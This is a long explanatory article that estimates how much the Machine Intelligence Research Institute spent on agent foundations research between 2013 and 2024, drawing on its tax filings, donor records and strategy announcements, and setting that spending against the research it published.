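# Spending on agent foundations compared with its research output

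## What is agent foundations, and who has paid for it?

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on idealized reasoning, decision-making and goal pursuit, meant to help make advanced AI safe. An "agent" here is anything that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to reach a goal. Researchers work mostly with definitions and proofs, and seldom run experiments on existing AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed most of the field from 2013 on, using donated money. MIRI's accounts and many of its papers are public, so anyone can compare the work's cost with its results, though whether it looks cheap or expensive depends on what one counts.

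### A question about the digits of π

How likely is it that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7? Someone who has not computed it would probably say one in ten, since there are ten digits and nothing favors any of them. Standard probability theory forbids that answer, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain. One of its rules is that a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it:

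if A ⇒ B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

The digit is a fixed fact of arithmetic. If it is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", in the logician's sense that the first cannot be true while the second is false. The rule then makes "the digit is a 7" at least as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. If it is some other digit, the same reasoning makes it certain that the digit is not a 7. The theory therefore allows only probabilities of 1 and 0, and a reasoner who says 10% because they haven't done the calculation yet has broken the rules.

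An obvious fix is to apply the rule only once somebody has proved the implication. That leaves open what probabilities to assign in the meantime, which should still meet some constraints. For example, a computer program can't return both 0 and 1 on the same input, so the probabilities of those two outcomes should add up to no more than 1 even before anyone has run it. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed treating probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Roughly, the prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. They found an algorithm that meets this condition, and the probability it gives each possible value of a late digit of π settles near 10% if there is no quick way to predict the digits. They also called the algorithm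 "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", which also describes much of the field's output.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the link to AI safety in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda that gave the field its name. They imagine a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. An observer may know every part of the machine and still not know where the ball will come out, because working out the answer takes too long. An AI system that predicts the effects of a plan, or of running a piece of software, is in the same position. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of such reasoning, so that designers would have grounds beyond testing for trusting a system smarter than themselves. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced the agenda on December 23,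 2014, under an earlier title.

The agenda's other problems are similar. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If the players are exact copies of one deterministic program, standard causal reasoning still favors defecting, because neither can affect the other's choice. But the copies are bound to choose alike, so they would do better by cooperating. The problem is to work out what the program should do, and whether the answer changes if the copy runs the same algorithm in another programming language or matches it only 98% of the time. The "shutdown problem" is to find preferences under which an agent turns itself off when someone presses a button, without wanting to cause or prevent the pressing. Another problem is how an agent could trust a smarter successor whose actions it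 cannot predict.

Soares and Fallenstein defend this kind of work with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an idealized machine would do it, by searching the tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but programmers learned from the description what a practical program had to approximate. Counting papers will not settle how much this research is worth. Readers who accept the analogy may value one such description more than many ordinary papers, while those who think advanced AI will come from methods these theories do not describe may put the value near zero.

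### What MIRI did, and when

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first it aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He gave up that assumption and, around 2003, turned the institute toward the dangers of such AI. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), by its present chief executive, Bourgon, the institute mainly tried from about 2006 to 2012 to build communities and fields of inquiry concerned with existential risk and clear thinking. It also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

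MIRI sold the Summit at the end of 2012 and took its current name in January 2013. In a strategic plan that April, quoted in the 2014 Slate Star Codex post *Tumblr on MIRI*, it committed to less public outreach and to mathematical research on "Friendly AI", the older term for what became agent foundations. Its period of openly published theory began with this plan.

In May 2016, MIRI added a second agenda to its work on agent foundations, on the safety of systems descended from present-day machine learning. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a large grantmaker and major funder of MIRI, noted then that a significant fraction of research time would go to the new agenda. MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing to push on agent foundations. The new work involved building software, much of it in the programming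 language Haskell, and looking for foundations of optimization more transparent than those of modern machine learning.

Little of that work became public. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced in November 2018 that most of MIRI's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them. Soares gave several reasons: writing up half-formed ideas took time and helped few people, an insight about safe AI might also help others build dangerous AI sooner, and researchers reported thinking more freely when their work was private. Soares conceded that prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.

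By December 2020 Soares had concluded that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 regrouping while supporting agent foundations and the 2017 programs on a smaller scale, and in 2023 it moved toward policy and public communication. Bourgon announced the change in January 2024, and the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called this work MIRI's top priority. MIRI (2024) reported that the agent foundations team left at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in the time available. MIRI now consists mostly of a communications team and a governance team, with a small amount of technical alignment research. Its 2026 announcements are about policy memos and a news channel, AI StopWatch.

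These phases overlap, which affects any estimate of what agent foundations cost. MIRI worked on agent foundations for about eleven and a half years, from the start of 2013 to the middle of 2024, but by Bourgon's dating it was the primary research focus for only about four of them, 2013 to 2016. Counting all of MIRI's spending since 2013 would therefore include unpublished software and, toward the end, press work. But MIRI was still paying people to work on agent foundations after 2016, so an estimate that ends there would leave out some of the spending.

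### The donors

Individuals have supported MIRI throughout. Soares (2015) reported that 263 donors gave $631,957 in that summer's fundraiser, an average of about $2,400 each, and MIRI (2018) counted 345 donors in that year's fundraiser. A few donors have given far more than the average. According to Slate Star Codex, the investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's largest donor as of 2014, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the third largest.

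Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research after paying experts to review it. It still recommended a grant in 2016, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated several million dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's cryptocurrency.

Much of this money went to MIRI as a whole. Open Philanthropy labeled its 2019 and 2020 grants "general support", which let MIRI decide how to divide the money among its research programs. A list of grants therefore shows who paid for MIRI, but only indirectly who paid for agent foundations. It can also mislead, because MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than a year after the agent foundations team had gone (MIRI, 2025).

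### What a Form 990 shows

The main public record of MIRI's finances is its Form 990, the annual tax return of a US nonprofit. It lists MIRI's revenue, expenses, assets and number of employees, and the pay of its officers and best-paid staff. It divides expenses among programs, management and fundraising. MIRI also uses the form to describe its largest programs in its own words and state what each cost.

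The form leaves out much of the information needed for this comparison. It has no line for hours worked on a particular research question, and the organization decides how broadly to define each program. The public copy omits donors' names. Unpaid work does not appear as an expense, so the form records no cost when an outside mathematician proves a theorem in the evenings and posts it on a forum. The form also has no systematic count of results. Spending labels can also cover more than their names suggest. MIRI's 2026 budget put $2.3 million of a projected $8 million or so under "Research", but that heading includes most of its governance work.

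Expenses measure the cost of research better than revenue does, because they fall in the year when people did the work. The two were close in 2015, when MIRI took in about $1.6 million and spent $1.65 million. But large gifts in 2020 and 2021 covered several years of spending, and at the end of 2024 MIRI still projected $16 million in reserves, although it had held no formal fundraiser since 2019. Treating revenue as the cost of research would make that cost look far too high in 2021 and far too low in the following years. MIRI also received some of the money while its purpose was still alignment research and spent it after that purpose had changed.

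### The comparison as a fraction

Setting spending beside output amounts to a division:

cost per output = attributed spending ÷ number of outputs

Attributed spending is the part of an organization's expenses that a stated rule assigns to agent foundations. The ratio of spending to output can instead use researcher-years as its numerator, where a researcher-year is one researcher working full time for a year. This removes differences in salaries and Berkeley rents, but it also leaves out the administrators and fundraisers who kept the researchers employed. Neither the numerator nor the denominator has a natural definition, so the ratio means nothing until someone defines both.

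In a 2014 argument recorded on Slate Star Codex, su3su2u1, a Tumblr user with a physics doctorate, counted six peer-reviewed papers and thirteen conference presentations since MIRI's founding, and called that "horribly unproductive" compared with a typical graduate student. The blog's author replied that MIRI had been largely an outreach organization until about a year earlier, and that its product was the attention AI risk had begun to get from scientists and the press. The two roughly agreed on the number of papers. Counting the presentations as well as the papers divides the cost per item by about three (19 ÷ 6 ≈ 3.2) for the same spending. Most of that spending came before MIRI turned to mathematics, so neither figure measures the cost of agent foundations.

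The count of outputs also depends on smaller choices. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda came out as a technical report in 2014 and as a book chapter in 2017, so it could be counted as one output or two, and if counted once, it could be placed in either year.

Soares would object to counting papers at all. The *2018 Update* describes the goal as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without continually talking nonsense. A few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. On this view, MIRI had paid for the ability to do so, and the paper on logical induction was evidence of that ability. This is a reasonable goal for a theorist, but outsiders can count only the papers, or perhaps the named results, meaning the theorems, frameworks and concepts that other researchers refer to by name.

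Nondisclosure makes the mismatch worse. After November 2018, MIRI's expenses still include the salaries of people doing unpublished work, but most of their results are not public. Counting those salaries raises the cost per published result without measuring how productive the researchers were. Excluding them requires separating the new research from agent foundations, and that division was unclear even inside MIRI. Soares described working mainly on the new research and stumbling on a solution to the original "tiling agents" problem, which belonged to the agent foundations agenda. Soares wrote that a paper on the solution would be out soon, or at least eventually.

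## How much has MIRI raised and spent, and how many people did it employ?

From 2010 through 2024, MIRI took in about $65.5 million and spent about $53.1 million. More than half of that spending came from 2018 to 2022, when agent foundations was no longer its main research focus. The staff stayed small, with about 30 people near the end of 2019 and 28 employees during 2024.

### The yearly accounts

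ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organization's database of nonprofit tax returns, gives figures from MIRI's Form 990 for each year from 2010 to 2024. The 2025 row in the table below comes from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, which follows slightly different accounting rules. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed at the end of the year, a rough measure of its reserves. The pay column is the sum of "executive compensation" and "other salaries and wages". All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

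| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 915 | 645 | 440 | 201 |
| 2011 | 946 | 956 | 430 | 321 |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,314 | 752 | 428 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 702 | 1,778 | 301 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 948 | 2,186 | 438 |
| 2015 | 1,659 | 1,653 | 2,257 | 629 |
| 2016 | 2,359 | 1,765 | 3,103 | 945 |
| 2017 | 5,938 | 2,123 | 7,647 | 1,166 |
| 2018 | 5,708 | 3,661 | 8,906 | 1,942 |
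| 2019 | 4,757 | 6,050 | 8,621 | 3,213 |
| 2020 | 7,840 | 7,716 | 9,559 | 4,114 |
| 2021 | 25,558 | 6,805 | 29,613 | 3,977 |
| 2022 | 1,907 | 5,329 | 23,760 | 3,540 |
| 2023 | 1,863 | 6,883 | 19,658 | 4,123 |
| 2024 | 1,535 | 6,509 | 15,242 | 4,306 |
| 2025 (audited) | 4,582 | 7,656 | 12,370 | 3,864 |

Grouped by period, and in millions of dollars, the filed figures add up as follows.

| Period | Revenue | Expenses | Share of expenses |
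|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 3.5 | 0.64 + 0.96 + 1.31 = 2.9 | 5% |
| 2013–2017 | 12.8 | 0.70 + 0.95 + 1.65 + 1.76 + 2.12 = 7.2 | 14% |
| 2018–2022 | 45.8 | 3.66 + 6.05 + 7.72 + 6.81 + 5.33 = 29.6 | 56% |
| 2023–2024 | 3.4 | 6.88 + 6.51 = 13.4 | 25% |
| Total | 65.5 | 53.1 | 100% |

MIRI's spending nearly halved in 2013, the year it turned to mathematics. It had just sold the Singularity Summit, and its income from programs dropped from $295,086 to $1,203. Its spending then grew elevenfold by 2020. MIRI spent a total of $5.1 million from 2013 to 2016, the four years when agent foundations was its main research focus, and it has spent more than that in every year from 2019 on. Any estimate of what the field cost therefore depends heavily on how much of the later spending is included.

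The reserves offer a check on these totals. MIRI began 2010 with about $170,000, which is what it held at the end of that year minus the year's surplus. Adding fifteen years of revenue and subtracting fifteen years of expenses gives, in millions:

0.17 + 65.47 − 53.06 = 12.58

MIRI ended 2024 with $15.24 million, which is $2.66 million more than its reported revenue and spending imply. Most of the difference is probably growth in the value of investments it had not yet sold, which Form 990 does not count as revenue. In 2024 these gains were $558,101, which exactly accounts for that year's difference.

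The estimate for spending before 2010 is rougher because ProPublica has the older returns but has not tabulated them. MIRI began accepting donations on April 8, 2001, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. If its spending rose in a straight line from zero in 2000 to $645,000 in 2010, it spent about $2.9 million from 2001 through 2009 ($645,000 × 4.5). If it had spent $645,000 in each of those nine years, the total would be $5.8 million, which is probably an upper limit. None of this money paid for the research program that began in 2013.

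### The gifts of 2021

MIRI's revenue in 2021 was $25.6 million, and its expenses were $6.8 million. Two gifts of cryptocurrency made up more than three quarters of the year's contributions. In May, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced that an anonymous investor had given 3,001 MKR, a token used to govern a project on the Ethereum blockchain. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin had given 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, the day before the announcement.

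The anonymous donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025.

MIRI's revenue was $25.6 million in 2021 and $5.3 million over the next three years combined. It spent $6.8 million in 2021 and $18.7 million over the next three years, drawing down its reserves, so revenue is a poor measure of what its research cost in those years. The agent foundations team had been gone for six months by the time MIRI could use the last and largest part of the anonymous gift. In 2025 MIRI spent more than twice as much on outreach as on research, including $350,309 on advertising, up from $250 the year before. Treating the whole gift as a cost of 2021 research would therefore include some of that advertising in the cost of agent foundations.

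The gift also has two different values in MIRI's accounts. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, its Form 990 for 2024, includes a schedule that tests how broad a charity's public support is. That schedule leaves out "unusual grants", and it shows only $5,307,865 in gifts for 2021, when total contributions were $25,771,321. Subtracting that figure and Buterin's gift from the total leaves the value at which MIRI apparently booked the tokens:

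25,771,321 − 5,307,865 − 4,378,159 = $16,085,297

The booked value is $492,468 more than MIRI got for the assets, and MIRI reported a loss of about that size on asset sales in 2021. It also fits the later accounts. At the end of 2024, MIRI still held $6,085,297 that it could not spend until 2025, which is exactly the booked value minus $2.5 million a year for four years.

The omission of unusual grants matters more than the half-million-dollar difference. The schedule's total for 2020 to 2024 is $16.3 million, but the donations in MIRI's yearly filings for those years add up to $36.8 million.

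### The largest donors

MIRI's four largest gifts are the two from 2021, a grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, in early 2026. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported the Moskovitz gift and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. It also reported that the December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including the $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The money reported in that post arrived after the agent foundations team had left.

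A few donors have given much of MIRI's money over its history. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, counts 4,813 contributors. It credits Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million, Buterin with $5.4 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $3.4 million, and Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation with $1.6 million each. The anonymous investor is not on the list but has given $16.6 million, including an earlier gift of $1.01 million. That investor, Open Philanthropy and Buterin together gave an amount equal to more than half of MIRI's revenue from 2010 to 2024. The listed totals include matching funds that a donor's gift brought in, so adding them could count some money twice.

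Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI came before MIRI turned to policy. A June 2022 article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, already put the total at almost $15 million.

Grants do not always appear in the accounts for the year the funder announced them. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant was about $7.7 million, but MIRI reported only $7.6 million in contributions from all donors that year, so it must have recorded part of the grant in another year. MIRI's 2021 announcement dates the anonymous investor's earlier gift to 2017, while its *Transparency and Financials* dates the gift to 2018 and lists a different anonymous cryptocurrency donor under 2017. A reader who combines the two pages could easily count one person as two.

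### Staff and pay

The 28 employees on the 2024 form include everyone who was on the payroll at any point in the year, even researchers who left in June, so the number on a typical day was probably lower. The count excludes contractors, among them the chief financial officer, Jimmy Rintjema, whom MIRI paid $117,221 for administrative services from outside the United States. The staff of 32 listed by Give Freely, a website that compiles data on charities, is weaker evidence than the form. It appears beside pay figures from the 2022 filing, so it may describe 2022.

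Pay gives a rough idea of MIRI's headcount in earlier years. In 2016 MIRI paid $303,381 to three officers and $641,934 to everyone else. If everyone else earned $70,000, as Soares did as executive director, there were about nine of them, for a staff of about twelve. The same method, using the $67,000 salary of the executive director at the time, gives about six people in 2014. These are guesses at full-time equivalents, and they are probably low because junior staff probably earned less.

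Average pay at MIRI, calculated as total pay divided by headcount, rose from about $79,000 in 2016 to about $154,000 in 2024. Over the same period, Soares's pay rose from $70,000 to $236,614 and Yudkowsky's from $122,490 to $599,970. Because spending has grown faster than the number of staff, comparing research output with dollars spent will make the later years look worse than comparing it with researcher-years.

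Dividing the staff by job is harder. ProPublica lists titles for ten MIRI employees in 2023, all of whom earned more than $140,000. Six had research titles, including Yudkowsky ("Head Researcher"), three were executives, and one managed research communications. The list covers the best-paid employees, so it gives little information about junior staff. By late 2025 the communications team had about seven members, including Yudkowsky and Soares.

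The audited accounts give a more complete breakdown, but it covers money, not staff. For 2025, they break down both salaries and total expenses.

| Function | Expenses, 2024 | Expenses, 2025 | Salaries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25M (50%) | $1.76M (23%) | $1.28M (33%) |
| Outreach | $1.76M (27%) | $3.80M (50%) | $1.84M (48%) |
| Management and general | $1.45M (22%) | $2.01M (26%) | $0.68M (18%) |
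| Fundraising | $0.02M (0%) | $0.09M (1%) | $0.06M (2%) |

The research row includes governance work, as it does in the 2026 budget. MIRI's description of its research program on the 2024 form mentions only governance work, although MIRI employed the agent foundations team for half of that year.

The same row also understates the cost of research, because MIRI books nearly all its rent under management. In 2025, it assigned $436 of its $483,304 in rent and occupancy costs to research. Dividing management and fundraising costs among programs in proportion to their spending would add 38% to each program ($2.09 million ÷ $5.56 million), raising the 2025 research figure from $1.76 million to about $2.4 million. That is closer to the full cost of research, which includes salaries, overhead and facilities, whichever budget pays for them.

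### Figures that are easy to misread

MIRI's spending forecasts have tended to be too low. Late in 2024, MIRI told donors that it expected to spend $5.6 million that year, but it reported $6.5 million in its filing, 16% more. In the same update, it forecast spending of $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025, and the audited figure was $7.7 million. For 2019, it budgeted at most $5.5 million and reported $6.05 million in its filing. It also forecast $16 million in reserves at the end of 2024 but held $14.8 million in cash and investments. MIRI was much more accurate about its past spending, telling donors that its annual expenses from 2019 to 2023 had ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, while the filings show $5.3 million to $7.7 million.

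The line that ProPublica calls "executive compensation" covers more than managers' pay. The form's own name for it includes "key employees", and in 2024 MIRI evidently reported the pay of many researchers and other staff there. The line rose from $0.54 million in 2022 to $3.13 million in 2024, or 48% of all expenses, but "other salaries and wages" fell from $3.00 million to $1.17 million over the same period, and total pay rose by only 22%. The four people with executive titles, including Yudkowsky, who was also head researcher, earned about $1.3 million between them. MIRI assigned $2.70 million of the $3.13 million to its programs. Across both lines, it charged $577,000 of pay to management, or 9% of expenses.

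Pay in 2024 is a poor guide to researchers' normal salaries because the agent foundations team left halfway through the year. Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, received $296,735 plus $222,834 in "other compensation" in 2024, compared with $179,782 and $26,856 in 2023. The 2024 figures can't be treated as a yearly salary, or doubled as if they covered six months.

MIRI's revenue can be measured in several ways. The "gross receipts" at the top of a Form 990 include the full sale price of any investments sold, while revenue includes only the gain. MIRI reported gross receipts of $2.62 million and revenue of $2.36 million for 2016, and $2.31 million and $1.53 million for 2024. Auditors also count gains on investments that MIRI still holds, so its audited revenue for 2024 was $2.07 million. Audited revenue for 2025 was $4.6 million, or about $4.2 million without those gains.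 Filed and audited expenses are much closer. For 2024 they differ by less than $28,000, all of it investment fees.

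## How much of the money went to agent foundations, and how much to other or unpublished work?

MIRI spent $50.1 million from 2013 through 2024, and probably about a third of that, or about $16 million, went to agent foundations. The figure could be as low as $9 million or as high as $43 million, depending mostly on how one treats research that MIRI never published. MIRI has not published its spending by research agenda, so any estimate relies on indirect evidence about who worked on what.

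### One agenda, then two

The estimates below leave out the years before 2013, when the institute spent its money mainly on outreach and conferences. They therefore exclude the cost of some early theory. MIRI (2016) dated its last major theoretical breakthrough on trusting a smarter successor to late 2012, just before the research program formally began.

From 2013 to 2015, agent foundations was MIRI's only technical agenda. MIRI also paid for workshops, a book on AI risk for general readers and office costs, but it described nearly all of its other activities as aimed, directly or indirectly, at producing more good alignment research. Counting everything MIRI spent in these years as agent foundations spending is defensible, though it slightly overstates the amount.

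In August 2016, MIRI announced that the machine learning agenda it had added in May would take up about half of its research effort. It listed six people who would concentrate on the agent foundations topics and five who would work on the machine learning agenda, which fits that estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares divided their time between research and writing. The count is only a rough guide to spending, because some of the eleven were outside associates and two had not yet joined the staff.

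MIRI reported in *2017 in review* (2018) that it had cut back its machine learning agenda because the problems looked less tractable than those on its other agendas. The researchers on that agenda moved on to other projects, which was the main reason MIRI spent less in 2017 than it had forecast.

### What the growth paid for

By then MIRI had begun the software-heavy research that became its largest focus. Its senior staff had come to think that human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, and wanted to try new approaches. Soares predicted in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that there would be fewer new public results that year than in 2015 or 2016, partly because of how many researcher hours MIRI was putting into each public area.

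The new work also let MIRI use good engineers. Before, it had known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI (2017) planned to add about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, but spent $3.7 million and $6.1 million.

Much of MIRI's spending above its 2018 forecast went to recruitment and office space. According to its *2018 in review* (2019), this included about $170,000 for nine interns, $54,000 in grants to people retraining for AI safety work, and about $300,000 to secure and renovate a larger office. Most of the other extra program money paid for workshops that introduced programmers to AI risk. MIRI ran eight of these in 2018, and one participant joined its staff full-time.

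MIRI (2019) expected to have 20 research staff by February 2020, up from 11 at the end of 2017. In its review of 2018, it credited results in agent foundations to only four of its research staff: Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Four people would be 36% of the research staff at the end of 2017 and 20% in early 2020. These shares are probably somewhat low, since research associates, contractors and interns also worked on the theory, and other staff may have done so without publishing.

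MIRI's 2020 budget is the most detailed breakdown of its costs in this period. MIRI projected spending of $6.8 million, including $3.56 million for research personnel, $0.51 million for research staff it had yet to hire, $1.4 million for general personnel, and about $0.8 million for the "cost of doing business", just over half of which was rent. The remaining half million or so presumably covered workshops and other programs.

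The budget lists researchers separately from other staff but does not break down spending by type of research. The $3.56 million line for researchers' pay comes to $178,000 for each of the 20 researchers, a slight overestimate because the line also covered interns and contractors. The whole budget comes to $340,000 per researcher, so an estimate based on full cost will be nearly twice one based on pay alone.

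MIRI spent more in 2020 than it had budgeted. Its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) attributed the increase largely to relocating staff and taking precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What the nondisclosure policy covered

Under the policy that Soares announced in November 2018, MIRI would withhold most of its results, whether they came from the new software work or from older lines of theory. It would usually release a result only when it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI had already been withholding more and more of its results since early 2017.

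Soares argued that MIRI should delay publishing, possibly for a long time, partly because it was uncertain what the research would turn out to be good for. It might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks a lower and an upper bound for each number so that the user knows how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If alignment theory were like that, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which is not enough by itself to recognize a picture of a cat but was central to developing machine learning systems that can. Publishing that kind of insight could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind the research would be.

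Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have more trouble attracting and evaluating researchers, outside scientists would give it less feedback, and people elsewhere working on the same problems would lose the benefit of its ideas. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018, it had more money and no longer saw outreach as its strength, so it was better able to accept them.

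Some theory stayed public, including Garrabrant and Demski's 2018 introduction to agent foundations, "Embedded Agency". "Embedded Agency" recast the field's problems as parts of one difficulty, which is how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In 2020, MIRI described two new frameworks as its most interesting public work. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames do not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

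However, MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, and that most of the work in the programs that ran alongside the 2017 research was also nondisclosed. Some of the missing output therefore probably belongs to agent foundations. The results of Garrabrant's forecasts for 2018 are consistent with this. Published progress, rated on a five-point scale, fell short of the forecast in three of five areas, and MIRI noted that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected.

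Outsiders learned little about the software work. In a 2019 question session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described the work as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing related things, and warned that he would have to leave many questions unanswered. In MIRI's fundraising post that year, Soares reported steady progress but was disappointed by how long it was taking to produce exciting results. When Soares gave up on the project a year later, he could not say whether the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory was to blame, and some staff still hoped to rescue parts of the work.

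### Three ways to count unpublished work

The simplest method is to include the cost of unpublished research and count its output as zero. A donor who wanted results that other researchers could use might reasonably do this, because they can't use research they can't read. But applying this method to all of MIRI's research would make agent foundations look expensive because of a software project that other people were largely responsible for.

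Another method excludes both the cost and the output of the unpublished work. This comes closer to measuring how productive the public theorists were, but it requires guessing how much the private work cost. It also gives organizations an incentive to keep their failures private, because their average improves each time evaluators leave out the cost of a failure.

The remaining method is to trust insiders' judgment of what the private work was worth. In 2018, a reviewer who compared AI safety groups' output with their budgets each year found it awkward to choose whether to do this. The reviewer argued for trust because some safety research may be dangerous to publish. In the reviewer's view, donors who refuse to fund work they cannot see give researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas to get funding, or to avoid important but risky subjects. The reviewer also saw no group clearly much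 better suited than MIRI to do secret research, if saving the world requires it.

The reviewer objected that secrecy looks the same from outside whether or not the work is good. Researchers might have failed to produce anything publishable, or might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets. A year later the reviewer conceded that MIRI's staff seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work. But the reviewer also noted that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless projects. Secrecy could also hurt the field by making it look unproductive to potential recruits.

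The reviewer suggested some ways around the problem. Donors could rely on researchers whose moral code they knew and trusted completely, but the reviewer did not think MIRI met that standard and doubted that many other organizations did. Large donors could also read the private work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but the reviewer had not heard of MIRI having such an arrangement.

The choice between trusting insiders about the research begun in 2017 and counting it as zero matters less now than it did in 2018, because insiders concluded in 2020 that the project had largely failed. Someone who trusted Soares's optimism in 2018 should presumably trust that conclusion too. MIRI has not separately judged the unpublished theory, so trusting insiders could still give that work a value above zero.

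### The end of the team

MIRI stopped employing an agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. It had first considered changing the team's focus, or making the team an independent group that would spend money raised specifically for it while MIRI handled its legal and financial administration. MIRI had the same arrangement with AI Impacts, a forecasting project. In the comments on the announcement, a MIRI employee explained that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the employee personally thought it was good that the work existed.

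In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted on August 8, 2024, Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" its agent foundations team. Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The process leading up to the decision had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year, so MIRI probably got less than half a year of research for the half year of agent foundations it paid for in 2024.

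MIRI's *Form 990* for 2024 lists Garrabrant and Demski among the officers and best-paid staff. Garrabrant's compensation was much higher than in 2023, so the team's last six months may have cost well over half as much as a normal year.

### Low, middle and high estimates

MIRI is unlikely to replace these estimates with exact figures. In 2025, a commenter on the EA Forum asked MIRI for a concrete list of its outputs and its budget over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested giving the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still running. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason MIRI had no such list. The employee said MIRI published some lists of outputs, and some budget breakdowns in some years, but wanted the freedom to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify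 every one exhaustively or defend it afterward. The employee added that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less money.

This makes sense for a charity that makes long-shot bets, and some donors may prefer it. But outsiders have to choose the percentages themselves. The table below applies three sets of percentages to the expenses in MIRI's filings, in millions of dollars.

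| Period | Expenses | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 3.30 | 75% = 2.48 | 100% = 3.30 | 100% = 3.30 |
| 2016 | 1.76 | 60% = 1.06 | 80% = 1.41 | 100% = 1.76 |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 25% = 0.53 | 50% = 1.06 | 100% = 2.12 |
| 2018 | 3.66 | 17% = 0.61 | 33% = 1.22 | 100% = 3.66 |
| 2019–2022 | 25.90 | 12.5% = 3.24 | 25% = 6.48 | 100% = 25.90 |
| 2023 | 6.88 | 12.5% = 0.86 | 25% = 1.72 | 65% = 4.47 |
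| 2024 | 6.51 | 10% = 0.65 | 20% = 1.30 | 32.5% = 2.12 |
| Total | 50.1 | 9.4 | 16.5 | 43.3 |

The middle estimate assumes that agent foundations accounted for the same share of MIRI's total spending as of its researchers. This spreads rent, management and recruitment evenly over all the research. The share is 100% through 2015. For 2016 it is about 80%, because MIRI announced the even split with machine learning in August:

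(7 ÷ 12) × 100% + (5 ÷ 12) × 50% ≈ 79%

The 50% for 2017 is a judgment, based on MIRI's description of agent foundations as a continuing "major focus" while it was also starting the new research. The percentages for 2018 to 2023 are based on the four researchers named earlier as a share of a growing team, rounded up to allow for associates, contractors and unpublished theory. There is less evidence for the years after 2020. MIRI scaled back the software research then, which would have raised the share of agent foundations, but it later began hiring for policy and communications, which would have lowered it. The 20% for 2024 is high for half a year because of Garrabrant's pay.

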